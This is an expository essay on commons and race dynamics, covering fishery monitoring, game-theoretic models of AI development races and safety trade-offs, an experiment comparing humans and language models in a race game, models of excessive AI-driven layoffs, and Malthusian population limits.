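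Hardin and Ostrom were partly describing different situations. In the fishery model, profits fall to zero because anyone can enter, whereas Ostrom's communities could exclude outsiders. Her cases show that ruin is not inevitable, but not how often self-government succeeds, since a study of surviving arrangements can easily miss the ones that failed.

New technology should help most with monitoring. Li and colleagues describe a model by Franz Weissing and Ostrom in which farmers take turns using an irrigation canal. The farmer whose turn it is may steal extra water, and the next in line can watch him. Suppose watching takes her 1 unit of effort, always reveals a theft and brings her a reward worth 10 units when it does. She will watch only if she expects him to steal at least one time in ten, and he will steal more if she stops watching, so theft settles at 10 per cent. A larger fine would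 not reduce this rate, because she would watch less often. A sensor that cut the effort of watching to 0.1 units would reduce theft to 1 per cent.

Many large ships carry transponders that broadcast their position, and researchers can infer from a ship's movements where it has been fishing. Rousseau and colleagues compared these signals with their own records for 2017 and found that the two agreed fairly well for the largest vessels, but that the signals missed much of the activity of small boats. They also warn that reception varies around the world and that the data may be manipulated on a large scale. Tracking can therefore give inspectors useful leads about large ships, though a missing signal does not prove illegal fishing. It is less useful for monitoring small-scale fleets, whose catching power is growing fastest.

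Technology can also weaken boundaries, since engines and navigation equipment let boats reach waters that only local people used to fish. Governments can respond with legal boundaries, as the United States did in 1976, but keeping foreigners out of Alaska's halibut fishery did not limit the number of Americans fishing there.

The number of users matters even if none of them breaks a rule. In the fishery with *q* = 0.02, a single owner could earn 49. Suppose a fixed number of owners shared it instead, each choosing how many boats to run to maximise their own long-run profit, given what the others do. Their combined profit would be about 44 with two owners, 16 with ten and only 2 with a hundred, because each owner in a larger group bears a smaller share of the damage from an extra boat. A technology that brings a hundred users to a stock that two used to share could therefore destroy most of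 the stock's value, even without improving anyone's gear.

Better monitoring can partly replace the informal oversight that small groups provide. About 5,000 people received halibut quotas in Alaska, too many to monitor each other informally. The programme's designers planned an electronic ledger that would deduct each landing from the quota holder's account as it happened. The ledger made it practical to hold thousands of people to individual limits, though a government still had to decide who got an account and punish those who exceeded their limits.

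## Races in which safety is traded for speed

Halibut crews who raced to fill their boats mainly endangered themselves, but in a race to build a dangerous new technology, an accident by the winner can harm everyone, including rivals who were careful. Precautions take time, so a competitor that skips some of them gains speed while everyone shares the added risk. Alaska's ledger helped because it showed who had exceeded a limit, but where there is no limit, learning how close a rival is can make the race more dangerous.

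### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c*, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins and builds its AI. The AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the losers took.

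A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to all of them. When *e* is 0, teams do not care who wins, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A team that drops all precautions adds 1 to its score. When *μ* is 10, differences in capability usually outweigh that, so a team gains little by being reckless, but when *μ* is 0.1, recklessness matters far more than capability.

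If there are two teams, with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, the risk of disaster depends on what they know about capability.

If the teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, they all choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team may be in this position if it knows its staff and budget but not how hard the problem is. A team that lowers *s* by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But it also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or the teams choose complete safety if that figure is above 1. In the example, *s* is exactly 1 and the risk is zero.

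If each team knows only its own capability, a team with capability *x* chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. In the example this is *x*/2. Weaker teams choose less safety because they would rarely win otherwise and so have little to lose. The stronger team always wins. Its capability averages 4/3, so its safety level averages 2/3 and the risk of disaster is 33 per cent.

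When both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety depends on how far ahead it is. Suppose it leads by 0.25 and chooses *s* = 0.5. Its rival could then win by choosing a safety level just under 0.25, which would raise its chance of success from zero to nearly 25 per cent. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.25. The rival could then win only by taking no precautions, which would make disaster certain. The race ends in disaster 75 per cent of the time. A leader that is ahead by 1 or more can choose complete safety and still win. In general, a leader ahead by Δ chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, up to 1. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk in the example is 42 per cent.

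This is a coordination failure. Before learning who is stronger, each team would expect a payoff of 0.5 if both took full precautions. With public information they expect only about 0.29.

The table compares the example with two other cases, calculated from the same formulas:

| | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
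| **5 teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2** | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| **2 teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 0.5** | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues point out an exception, shown in the last row. When *μ* and *e* are both low, public information can be safer than private information. In that case, even the most capable team possible would choose a safety level of only 0.33 if it could not see its rival's capability. If it could see that it was 0.25 ahead, it would choose 0.5.

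Adding teams usually increases the danger, but not always. With private information, *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent, because only weak teams take risks in that case and the strongest of five teams is rarely weak.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity through joint projects and shared discoveries, and merging teams where possible. They also suggest keeping capabilities secret when enmity or *μ* is high, but acknowledge that secrecy can hinder the trust an agreement needs.

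### When information makes a race safer

In this model, the team with the highest score is certain to win, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) adds luck. A state whose score is *d* higher than its rival's wins with odds of exp(*md*) to 1, where a larger *m* gives luck less influence. A lead of 0.25 gives a 56 per cent chance of winning when *m* is 1 and a 99 per cent chance when *m* is 20.

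When luck matters more, states gain less by cutting safety, so they generally take fewer risks. Risk-taking falls most when two states know they have equal capabilities, because such states had been cutting safety for even a slight advantage. With enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, public information is more dangerous than private information when *m* is above about 6, and safer when it is below. Having no information remains at least as safe as having private information throughout.

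Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, each state's caution protects it less, so both take less care. When the two states contribute equally to the risk and enmity is 0.9, their formula for the no-information case implies that states already sacrificing some safety would reduce their safety level by a further 45 per cent.

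Emery-Xu and colleagues' historical evidence is weaker than their mathematics. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of intercontinental missiles, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the American build-up that followed as an example of a state taking risks because it wrongly thinks it is behind. But the United States had only 40 of these missiles in 1961, when it learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Most of the build-up came after that, reaching more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so fear of being behind is at best a partial explanation.

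They also argue that American scientists published their work on nuclear fission freely while a bomb seemed far off, and began hiding it around 1940 as success looked more likely. Estimates of the uranium needed had ranged from one pound to 44 tons. The move to secrecy fits the prediction that states become less cautious as a race becomes more decisive, although the outbreak of war could also explain it.

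A distant rival can be more dangerous than a close one. In the model of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind waits until it catches up before using a risky technology, provided it is fairly weak or the two states are only moderately hostile. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that, in the same line of research, a larger gap increases the risk when hostility is high. Whether revealing a rival's progress is dangerous therefore depends on how much luck is involved, how hostile the competitors are and how far apart they turn out to be.

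Other models focus on the structure of the industry rather than on information. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most capable people. In their model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and makes a catastrophe more likely if AGI arrives. Above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them, which can be rational if each expects a rival's success to be even worse. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can make the outcome more or less dangerous, depending on whether the market is above or below the critical size.

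*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that competitors always deploy AGI earlier than would be best for society. It proposes making developers liable for harm and sharing the prize so that coming first matters less.

### People and language models in the same race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. Participants played in pairs and chose in each round between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), who later had language models play the same game, report in *Humans Are More Diverse* that the prize was 100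 points.

The player who was ahead at the end won the prize but could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe. Losers kept their earnings from each round. Unlike the disaster in Armstrong's model, the setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk.

The payoffs give players a strong incentive to play unsafe. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always play safe tie and earn 59 points each. A player who makes one unsafe move against a rival who always plays safe wins the whole prize, and can expect about 99 points even when the maximum risk is 90 per cent. If both always play unsafe, they can expect about 61 points each at a maximum risk of 10 per cent, 27 at 60 per cent and 7 at 90 per cent. Racing is therefore a coordination failure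 only at the two higher levels of risk, where both players would do better if both played safe.

The results did not support the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered. Players chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60 per cent, and a separate measure of their willingness to take risks did not predict their choices.

The researchers then looked for other patterns. Their main regressions covered 338 participants and 2,888 decisions. The clearest finding was that a rival's unsafe play raised the odds of a participant playing unsafe afterwards by roughly 80 per cent, other things being equal.

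The evidence about falling behind is weaker, even though the paper's title refers to it. After a round in which both players had chosen safe development, a player who was further ahead was less likely to switch to unsafe development, but the result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimated effect of being ahead was small and in the opposite direction. These analyses were exploratory, so they need repeating with new participants. The experiment also had no condition without a rival, so it cannot show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition.

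Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model in which successful strategies spread. When success strongly affects which strategies spread, the model predicts 98 per cent unsafe play at a maximum risk of 60 per cent and only 2 per cent at 90 per cent. People showed no such drop. The model fits their behaviour best when success has very little influence and random variation mostly determines behaviour, so this fit only weakly supports a strategic explanation.

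Pham and colleagues compared the human players with seven language models. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56 per cent of the time. The models ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33 per cent. Games played by the same model were also much more alike than games played by people.

The models responded to the game in different ways that the averages don't show. Claude Opus 5 played unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, which is close to the strategy that maximizes payoff for a player facing a copy of itself. Claude Sonnet 5, like the human players, responded mainly to its opponent's last move.

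It isn't clear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail on an eighth, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time and expected payoffs only 17 per cent. The other models may have done better.

Describing a company's executive in the prompt as risk-seeking instead of risk-averse raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. How such models behave in a real race could therefore depend heavily on their owners' instructions.

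### Anthropic's conditional pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Policy for managing the risks of increasingly capable models. The policy used to include a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, but version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

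The leader in Armstrong's public-information race similarly takes full precautions when it is far ahead and cuts them when a rival is close.

The argument for such a condition is that a company that stops alone may lose the race to a less careful one. In the model, though, a one-sided pledge still makes the race safer. When *e* = 1 and the leader is 0.25 ahead, the risk of disaster without a pledge is 75 per cent. If the leader commits to full precautions, its rival wins with a safety level just under 0.75, and the risk falls to about 25 per cent. If the rival commits instead, the leader can take full precautions and still win, and the risk falls to zero.

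These results hold only if the competitor sees the pledge, believes it and understands the danger. A competitor that underestimates the danger might cut safety far more than it needs to, and the leader's pledge could then increase the risk. A pledge by the second-placed team also achieves little if a third team is close behind.

The news site Transformer covered the change in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). Anthropic still voluntarily suspended some of its higher-risk training for several weeks that summer, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). But a company that decides case by case whether to pause gives its rivals less assurance than one that has made a promise, and so less reason to slow down themselves.

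### Is racing in a state's own interest?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, deny that competition between states over AGI is a prisoner's dilemma. Supporters of racing believe that the first state to control AGI could dominate all the others. On that view, racing is a dominant strategy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise the payoffs in three steps, using numbers that matter only for their order:

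| A state's payoff when | It races alone | Neither races | Both race | Only its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Supporters' view** | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| **Adding the dangers of a race** | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| **Doubting that the winner dominates** | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| **Adding the gains from cooperation** | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The dangers in the first revision include losing control of AI, misuse by whoever controls it, and a war to stop a rival from getting it. Technical research might make AI follow its developers' intentions, but that would not prevent misuse or war. Much safety research consists of tests for dangerous abilities, and these tests are of little use to a developer that would lose too much by stopping after a bad result.

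For the second revision, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that domination probably requires a large lead, which would be hard to keep. Rivals could steal the winning model or sabotage the data centres that run it. An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, might create a large lead, but the leading state would also find it harder to stay in control.

The last row of the table is a stag hunt, so each state prefers to hold back if the other does. The first two revisions don't produce this result on their own, because in the third row racing is still never worse than holding back and is better if the rival races. The conclusion therefore depends on raising the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum justify by pointing to what cooperation and deterrence could achieve. Someone who doubts that states can verify and enforce an agreement has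 little reason to accept that increase.

Even in the final version, a state's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. With these numbers, it should hold back only if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that its rival will too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race whatever happens. They consider that certainty unrealistic, partly because a state that races gives its rival a reason to do the same. They also note that extinction could be much worse than domination by a rival. If it is, and if a second racer adds enough to the risk of extinction, a state could do better by holding back even when its rival is certain to race.

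*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each choose between pausing completely and racing with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and looks for conditions under which both would choose a moratorium out of self-interest. The results depend on factors such as the winner's advantage and how uncertain it is that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, is possible. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, similarly lets readers enter their own estimates of the chance of disaster.

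Rivals' intentions matter as much as the payoffs. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that no race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many developers released their models openly. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue more narrowly that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They advise the United States to improve safety on its own and with others, and to avoid provoking China into a race. If they are right about China, fear of a determined rival is a poor reason for the United States to race now, and racing out of that fear could lead China to race too.

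## Firms that automate faster than suits them jointly

Firms can also harm each other by laying off each other's customers. A firm that replaces staff with AI keeps everything it saves on wages, but the people it lays off spend less at other firms too. When many firms do this at once, the lost sales can cancel out most of what each one saves.

### The layoff trap

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model a sector with *N* identical firms. A person does a task for a wage *w*, and AI does the same task for *c*, so automating it saves *s* = *w* − *c*. Displaced workers recover a share *η* of their lost wages through new jobs or benefits. Workers spend a share *λ* of their income on the sector's products, while the firms' owners spend nothing on them. Each automated task therefore reduces spending on the sector by

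*ℓ* = *λ*(1 − *η*)*w*

The firms split the market equally, so the one that automates the task loses only *ℓ*/*N* in sales. Its rivals lose the rest.

Tasks also get harder to automate as a firm works through them. Once it has automated a share *a* of its tasks, fitting AI to the next one costs *ka*. A firm stops when this cost and its own lost sales add up to the saving, which happens at

*a* = (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k*

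The firms' joint profit would be highest if they all stopped at (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*.

Suppose a task costs $1 when a person does it and 30 cents when AI does, so automating it saves 70 cents (*s* = 0.7). Workers spend half their income on the sector (*λ* = 0.5) and recover 30 per cent of lost wages (*η* = 0.3), so each automated task removes 35 cents of spending. With ten firms (*N* = 10), the firm that automates the task loses only 3.5 cents of its own sales, so it keeps automating until fitting AI to the next task costs 66.5 cents. If *k* = 1, it automates 66.5 per cent of its tasks, although joint profit would be highest at 35 per cent.

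The table gives one firm's gain in cents, averaged over all its tasks, compared with a sector where nobody automates:

| | Other nine automate 35% | Other nine automate 66.5% |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm automates 35%** | 6.1 | −3.8 |
| **Firm automates 66.5%** | 11.1 | 1.2 |

Automating 66.5 per cent earns the firm about 5 cents more in either column, so it is a dominant strategy. All ten firms do it and gain 1.2 cents each instead of 6.1. Workers' income, including what they recover after a layoff, also falls, from 75.5 cents per task to 53.5.

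### More competitors and better AI

A firm with no competitors would lose the full 35 cents of sales itself and would stop at 35 per cent. Each additional competitor takes on some of that loss, so firms in crowded markets hold back less:

| Firms | Share of tasks automated | Firm's gain per task | Workers' income per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 6.1 cents | 75.5 cents |
| 2 | 52.5% | 4.6 cents | 63.3 cents |
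| 10 | 66.5% | 1.2 cents | 53.5 cents |
| 100 | 69.7% | 0.1 cents | 51.2 cents |

With these numbers, a hundred firms use up almost all the gain from automation, much as a large number of contestants use up the prize in Tullock's model.

The effect of better AI depends on how it improves. If its cost falls from 30 cents to 10, the share of tasks that firms automate and the share that would be best for them jointly both rise by 20 points, to 86.5 and 55 per cent, so the gap between them stays the same.

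The gap widens when AI produces more than the person it replaces, because a firm can then automate to take customers from its rivals. Suppose AI produces 10 per cent more per task, and half the sector's sales before automation came from customers other than its own workers. Each firm then automates about 73 per cent of its tasks. The share that maximises joint profit is still 35 per cent, because the extra output lowers prices without raising the firms' total revenue. Since all the firms expand together, none gains market share, and each ends up about 1 cent per task worse off than if none had automated.

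### Why the proposed remedy is a tax

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare several policies by whether they change a firm's decision about its next task. Their formulas give these results for the example:

| Policy | Firms automate | Best for firms jointly |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 66.5% | 35% |
| **Basic income, or a tax on profits** | 66.5% | 35% |
| **Workers receive all profits** | 63.6% | 35% |
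| **Five of the ten firms form a pact** | 52.5% in the pact, 66.5% outside | 35% |
| **Retraining doubles *η* to 0.6** | 68% | 50% |
| **Tax of 31.5 cents per automated task** | 35% | 35% |

A universal basic income pays everyone the same whether or not they have lost a job, so it raises a firm's sales by an amount that doesn't depend on how many tasks the firm automates. A tax on profits takes the same percentage at every level of automation, so the most profitable level doesn't change. Retraining narrows the gap between how much firms automate and how much would suit them jointly, mainly by raising the amount that would suit them jointly.

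The pact works like the Filter Pact on Alexander's lake. Its members gain 2.1 cents per task, compared with 1.2 without it, but firms outside gain 3.6. A member that secretly went back to 66.5 per cent automation would gain another cent, and rivals would struggle to catch it because they can't easily see how much of its work AI does.

The tax charges each firm for the sales its rivals lose, which is *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*) per task. It raises an average of 11 cents per task across all tasks, and whether firms benefit depends on how that revenue is used. If the government returns it to firms as a fixed payment unrelated to their own automation, they gain 6.1 cents compared with no automation. If the money leaves the sector, they lose 4.9 cents. If it goes to workers as an unconditional payment, half comes back as sales and firms gain 0.6 cents, slightly less than with no tax. The tax can therefore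 make both firms and workers better off, but only with some uses of the revenue.

Tax inspectors would also have to count automated tasks. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest using payroll records, AI purchases and mandatory reports. That may work when a firm replaces a call centre, but counting would be much harder when a firm gradually reorganises its work and hires fewer people. A tax in one country could also push automation abroad. If AI produced 10 per cent more per task, as in the earlier example, the tax would have to rise to about 39 cents.

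In *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All, and the Tax*, Santens (2026) accepts the case for a tax but disputes the conclusion about basic income. He would let firms avoid the tax by sharing their gains, for example through lower prices or a four-day week at full pay. In the model, a shorter week at full pay preserves workers' spending, but a price cut does not replace the income of laid-off workers.

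Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also qualify their conclusion about basic income. If AI becomes so cheap and easy to install that automating everything maximises firms' joint profit, there is no excess automation for a tax to correct. The remaining problem is how income is distributed, and in that case they favour a basic income funded by a tax on profits.

### When expectations decide the outcome

In the layoff trap, a firm automates 66.5 per cent of its tasks whatever it expects its rivals to do. Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, change one assumption and get a coordination game. In their model, firms that keep a full team earn more from each extra customer than firms that automate, perhaps because people can tailor the service or check the work. Automated firms have lower fixed costs because they rent AI only when orders come in. A full team is therefore worth its cost only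 in a large market, and the size of the market depends partly on how many firms keep their teams.

Let *d* be the share of payroll that automation saves and *κ* the extra profit a full team earns per dollar of market size. Let *μ* be the share of wages that workers spend locally, and *q* the size of the market relative to payroll when every firm keeps its team. If wages are fixed, there are two equilibria when

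*κq*/(1 + *κμ*) < *d* < *κq*

The right-hand condition means a team pays for itself if all other firms keep theirs, and the left-hand condition means it doesn't pay for itself if all the others automate.

Banerjee and Wang's central illustration uses *q* = 2.61, *μ* = 0.61 and *κ* = 0.15, which puts the limits at 35.9 and 39.2 per cent. Suppose a full team costs $100 and automation saves $37.50 of that. If every firm keeps its team, the market is worth $261 per firm. A team then adds 15 per cent of that, or $39.15, which is more than automation would save. If every firm automates, workers spend less and the market shrinks to about $238 per firm. A team would then add only $35.72, so a firm that rebuilt its team alone would lose $1.78. Both situations are equilibria, but all firms earn more in the first. The tipping point comes when about 52 per cent of firms have full teams.

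Expectations matter because firms can reorganise only occasionally. A firm that expects others to automate soon may do so now, even if a team still pays for itself today. Suppose each firm can reorganise about once every two years, at no cost, and discounts future profits by 5 per cent a year. Banerjee and Wang's formulas then imply that if between 8 and 99 per cent of firms start with full teams, the sector can move towards either full automation or full teams, depending on what firms expect.

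Switching costs narrow this range. It disappears if automating and rebuilding a team together cost more than about a third of a year's payroll, which they well might once severance, recruitment and training are included. Banerjee and Wang also show that if public shocks are sometimes large enough to make either choice dominant, each sequence of shocks leads to only one possible path.

A shared forecast therefore has different effects in the two models. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that within a year "the majority of companies will reach the same conclusion". In the layoff trap, this prediction would not change how much other firms automate, and neither would a warning that they will all regret it. In Banerjee and Wang's model it could help bring about the layoffs it describes, while credible news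 that most firms planned to keep their staff could help prevent them.

The remedies also differ. In the layoff trap, the tax has to stay in place as long as layoffs reduce spending. If every firm in the $100 example had automated, a subsidy of slightly more than $1.78 would make rebuilding a team worthwhile. The government could withdraw the subsidy once 52 per cent of firms had rebuilt, provided firms expected the recovery to continue. If they remained pessimistic and switching was free, the subsidy would have to continue until nearly all of them had rebuilt. The subsidy only moves the sector to the better equilibrium. Banerjee and Wang would add a separate correction because each firm ignores benefits to customers and other firms.

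The example's main weakness is its narrow range. If *κ* were 0.14 instead of 0.15, every firm would automate, and if it were 0.16, every firm would keep its team. Banerjee and Wang took *q* from US census figures for professional services, but they did not measure *κ* and instead chose illustrative values with typical profit margins in mind. Falling wages narrow the range further because they make teams cheaper. If wages fall by 0.15 per cent for each 1 per cent fall in local employment, the range shrinks from 3.3 percentage points to 1.2.

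The model is more useful for identifying businesses where expectations could matter. A law firm whose clients pay extra for a lawyer's judgement may fit it. A company that handles routine billing queries probably doesn't, because customers may gain nothing from having a person answer. Automation at such companies could still reduce local spending and so push the law firm towards automating.

### Does the lost spending come back?

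Both models depend on wages leaving the market where displaced workers used to spend them. In the layoff trap, spending by the firms' owners does little to curb excess automation. If owners spent half of their profits on the sector's products, firms would still automate 63.6 per cent of tasks, because each firm's rivals would still bear most of the sales lost through its layoffs.

Falling prices are a bigger problem for the claim that over-automation is pure waste. In the basic version of the model, firms always produce the same amount and lower their prices until all of it sells. If half the sector's sales before automation again came from outside customers, the price falls by about 13 per cent as automation rises from 35 to 66.5 per cent. Workers buy 19 per cent less, but outside customers buy 14 per cent more. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas count only profits and workers' incomes, so they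 leave out the outside customers' gain. They acknowledge that, in the version with more productive AI, their measure understates the improvement in what people can consume.

New jobs could remove the problem. If displaced workers recovered all their lost income, *ℓ* would be zero, and if they found better-paid work, firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider this unlikely in the near term because workers displaced in the past suffered large, lasting losses in earnings. In Banerjee and Wang's model, new jobs help only if they are local. If displaced workers quickly replaced half their lost earnings nearby, the range with two equilibria would shrink by about half.

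Monetary policy raises the most serious doubt about the tax. Automation shifts income from workers to owners, who save more of it, so total saving rises. Interest rates then fall until investment and borrowing absorb the extra saving, and total demand recovers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that no corrective tax is needed in an economy where this adjustment works smoothly. They argue that it fails when interest rates are already near zero, or when displaced workers can't borrow against future income. Their model has no interest rate, so they haven't proved this. The case for the tax also depends on economic conditions, since a central bank with room to cut rates can offset at least some of the lost demand.

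Governments can replace lost spending through benefits and stimulus payments, but their revenue would also fall if AI displaced many workers. According to RAND's *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, taxes on labour provide about two-thirds of US federal revenue, and displacing even 10 per cent of high earners would cause a fiscal shock comparable to a recession. RAND's researchers estimate that AI could displace 10 to 15 per cent of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years. The government could borrow to cover a temporary gap, but a lasting one would require other taxes.

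Political disagreement could also delay a response. In a discussion on 12 November, economist Paul Krugman predicted that if AI investment collapsed within two years, the White House and Congress would not agree on any fiscal support, according to IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options*. Economist Jason Furman made no prediction but pointed to the aggressive response to COVID. He was more worried that firms would not rehire after AI-related layoffs in a recession. That outcome resembles Banerjee and Wang's low-demand equilibrium, in which firms stay automated because the market has become too small to support their former teams.

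### Evidence on jobs and spending

Evidence that AI is displacing workers is still limited and mostly concerns young people. In earlier work, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used payroll records from the company ADP to follow employment by age in occupations such as customer service and software development. In their August 2026 update, they found no widespread displacement, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers.

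SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, finds the timing of the effect somewhat surprising, because AI could do very little in 2022. It lists rising interest rates, excess hiring during the pandemic and remote work as other possible causes. Remote work could hurt young applicants if, for example, it makes beginners harder to train. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI are also easy to do from home, so comparing them with other jobs may not separate the effect of AI from that of remote work.

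Layoff announcements have a different weakness, because they record the reasons employers choose to give. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that US employers announced more than a million job cuts in 2025 and cited AI for roughly 55,000 of them, or about 5 per cent. They also cite an estimate that about 80 per cent of US workers do some tasks that language models could affect. That estimate includes tasks where AI would help the worker, so it does not predict layoffs.

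None of this evidence shows that layoffs at one firm have reduced another's sales. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas regard two developments in early 2026 as consistent with their model. Business investment overtook consumer spending as the main contributor to US growth, and the personal saving rate fell to 3.6 per cent in March. But investment would also be strong if the money that workers no longer spend were returning to the economy by another route. Much of that money may not reach American firms, since Furman estimates that the United States imports about 75 per cent of its data-centre investment. Households may be saving less because they have lost income or because they feel secure.

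Neither *The AI Layoff Trap* nor *The Reverse Big Push* measures the effect on demand. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose looking for mass layoffs that coincide with falling profits, but acknowledge that displacement has not yet been large or fast enough to produce this pattern. Even if it appeared, price competition could explain part of it, since firms that all cut their costs may pass the savings on to customers. A more direct test would compare towns that had similar economies before AI but different numbers of AI-related layoffs. If the models are right, shops and services that had not automated should lose more sales in the towns with more layoffs, and the loss should be smaller where displaced workers quickly found new jobs.

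## Slack: where surplus comes from and how competition uses it up

Automation that raises total output could give people slack, meaning resources or time beyond what they need to survive competition. How long the slack lasts depends largely on how fast their competitors can multiply. The oldest model of this is about human populations.

### Why better ploughs did not make people richer

Thomas Malthus argued that a gain in food would eventually produce more people instead of richer ones. In a simple version of his model, income per head is

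*y* = *A*/√*P*

where *P* is the population and *A* stands for technology and the quality of the land. Income falls as the population grows because the amount of land is fixed, so each new worker adds less than the one before. People need an income of 1 to survive and replace themselves. When income is higher, the population grows, and when it is lower, the population shrinks.

Suppose *A* is 10. The population settles at 100, where income per person is 1. Better ploughs then raise *A* to 20, and income per person doubles to 2. The population grows in response, and when it reaches 400, income per person is back to 1. Boats entering an open fishery use up its profits in the same way.

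The gain can still last a long time. A population growing by 1 per cent a year takes about 140 years to quadruple, so several generations would live better than their ancestors. Steady invention could keep income above 1 permanently, but only if *A* grows more than half as fast as the population can. If the population can grow by 2 per cent a year, *A* must grow by more than about 1 per cent a year.

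Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, tested Malthus's theory by comparing pre-industrial societies between 1 and 1500 CE. Those with better technology or more productive land had denser populations, but their standard of living was not detectably higher. Because dense populations may also produce more inventions, Ashraf and Galor relied on differences in technology and land that population density had not caused. Estimates of living standards for this period are rough, so a modest improvement could go undetected. Even so, denser populations without clearly higher living standards are what the theory predicts.

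*Population, Technology, and Growth* (Galor and Weil, 1997) models how societies escaped. At first, technology improved slowly and population growth cancelled out the gains. Then progress sped up, and population growth absorbed only part of the extra output. Finally, birth rates fell even as incomes rose. Galor and Weil argue that faster progress made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each. In the example, if the population had stopped growing at 200, income would have stayed at 1.41, and every later improvement in *A* would have raised it further.

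### Hanson's dream time

The economist Robin Hanson thinks this escape is temporary. In *This is the Dream Time*, he argues that income per head has risen recently only because total income has grown faster than population, which cannot continue forever. Even if income only doubled every century, it would grow by a factor of about 10³⁰⁰⁰ in a million years, and Hanson estimates that the galaxy contains only about 10⁷⁰ atoms.

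Population growth could resume. Some groups, such as the Hutterites, have many more children than their neighbours. If such a group made up 0.1 per cent of a population and grew by 3 per cent a year while everyone else's numbers stayed constant, it would outnumber them after about 234 years. Hanson concludes that most of our distant descendants will live near subsistence unless strong central controls prevent it.

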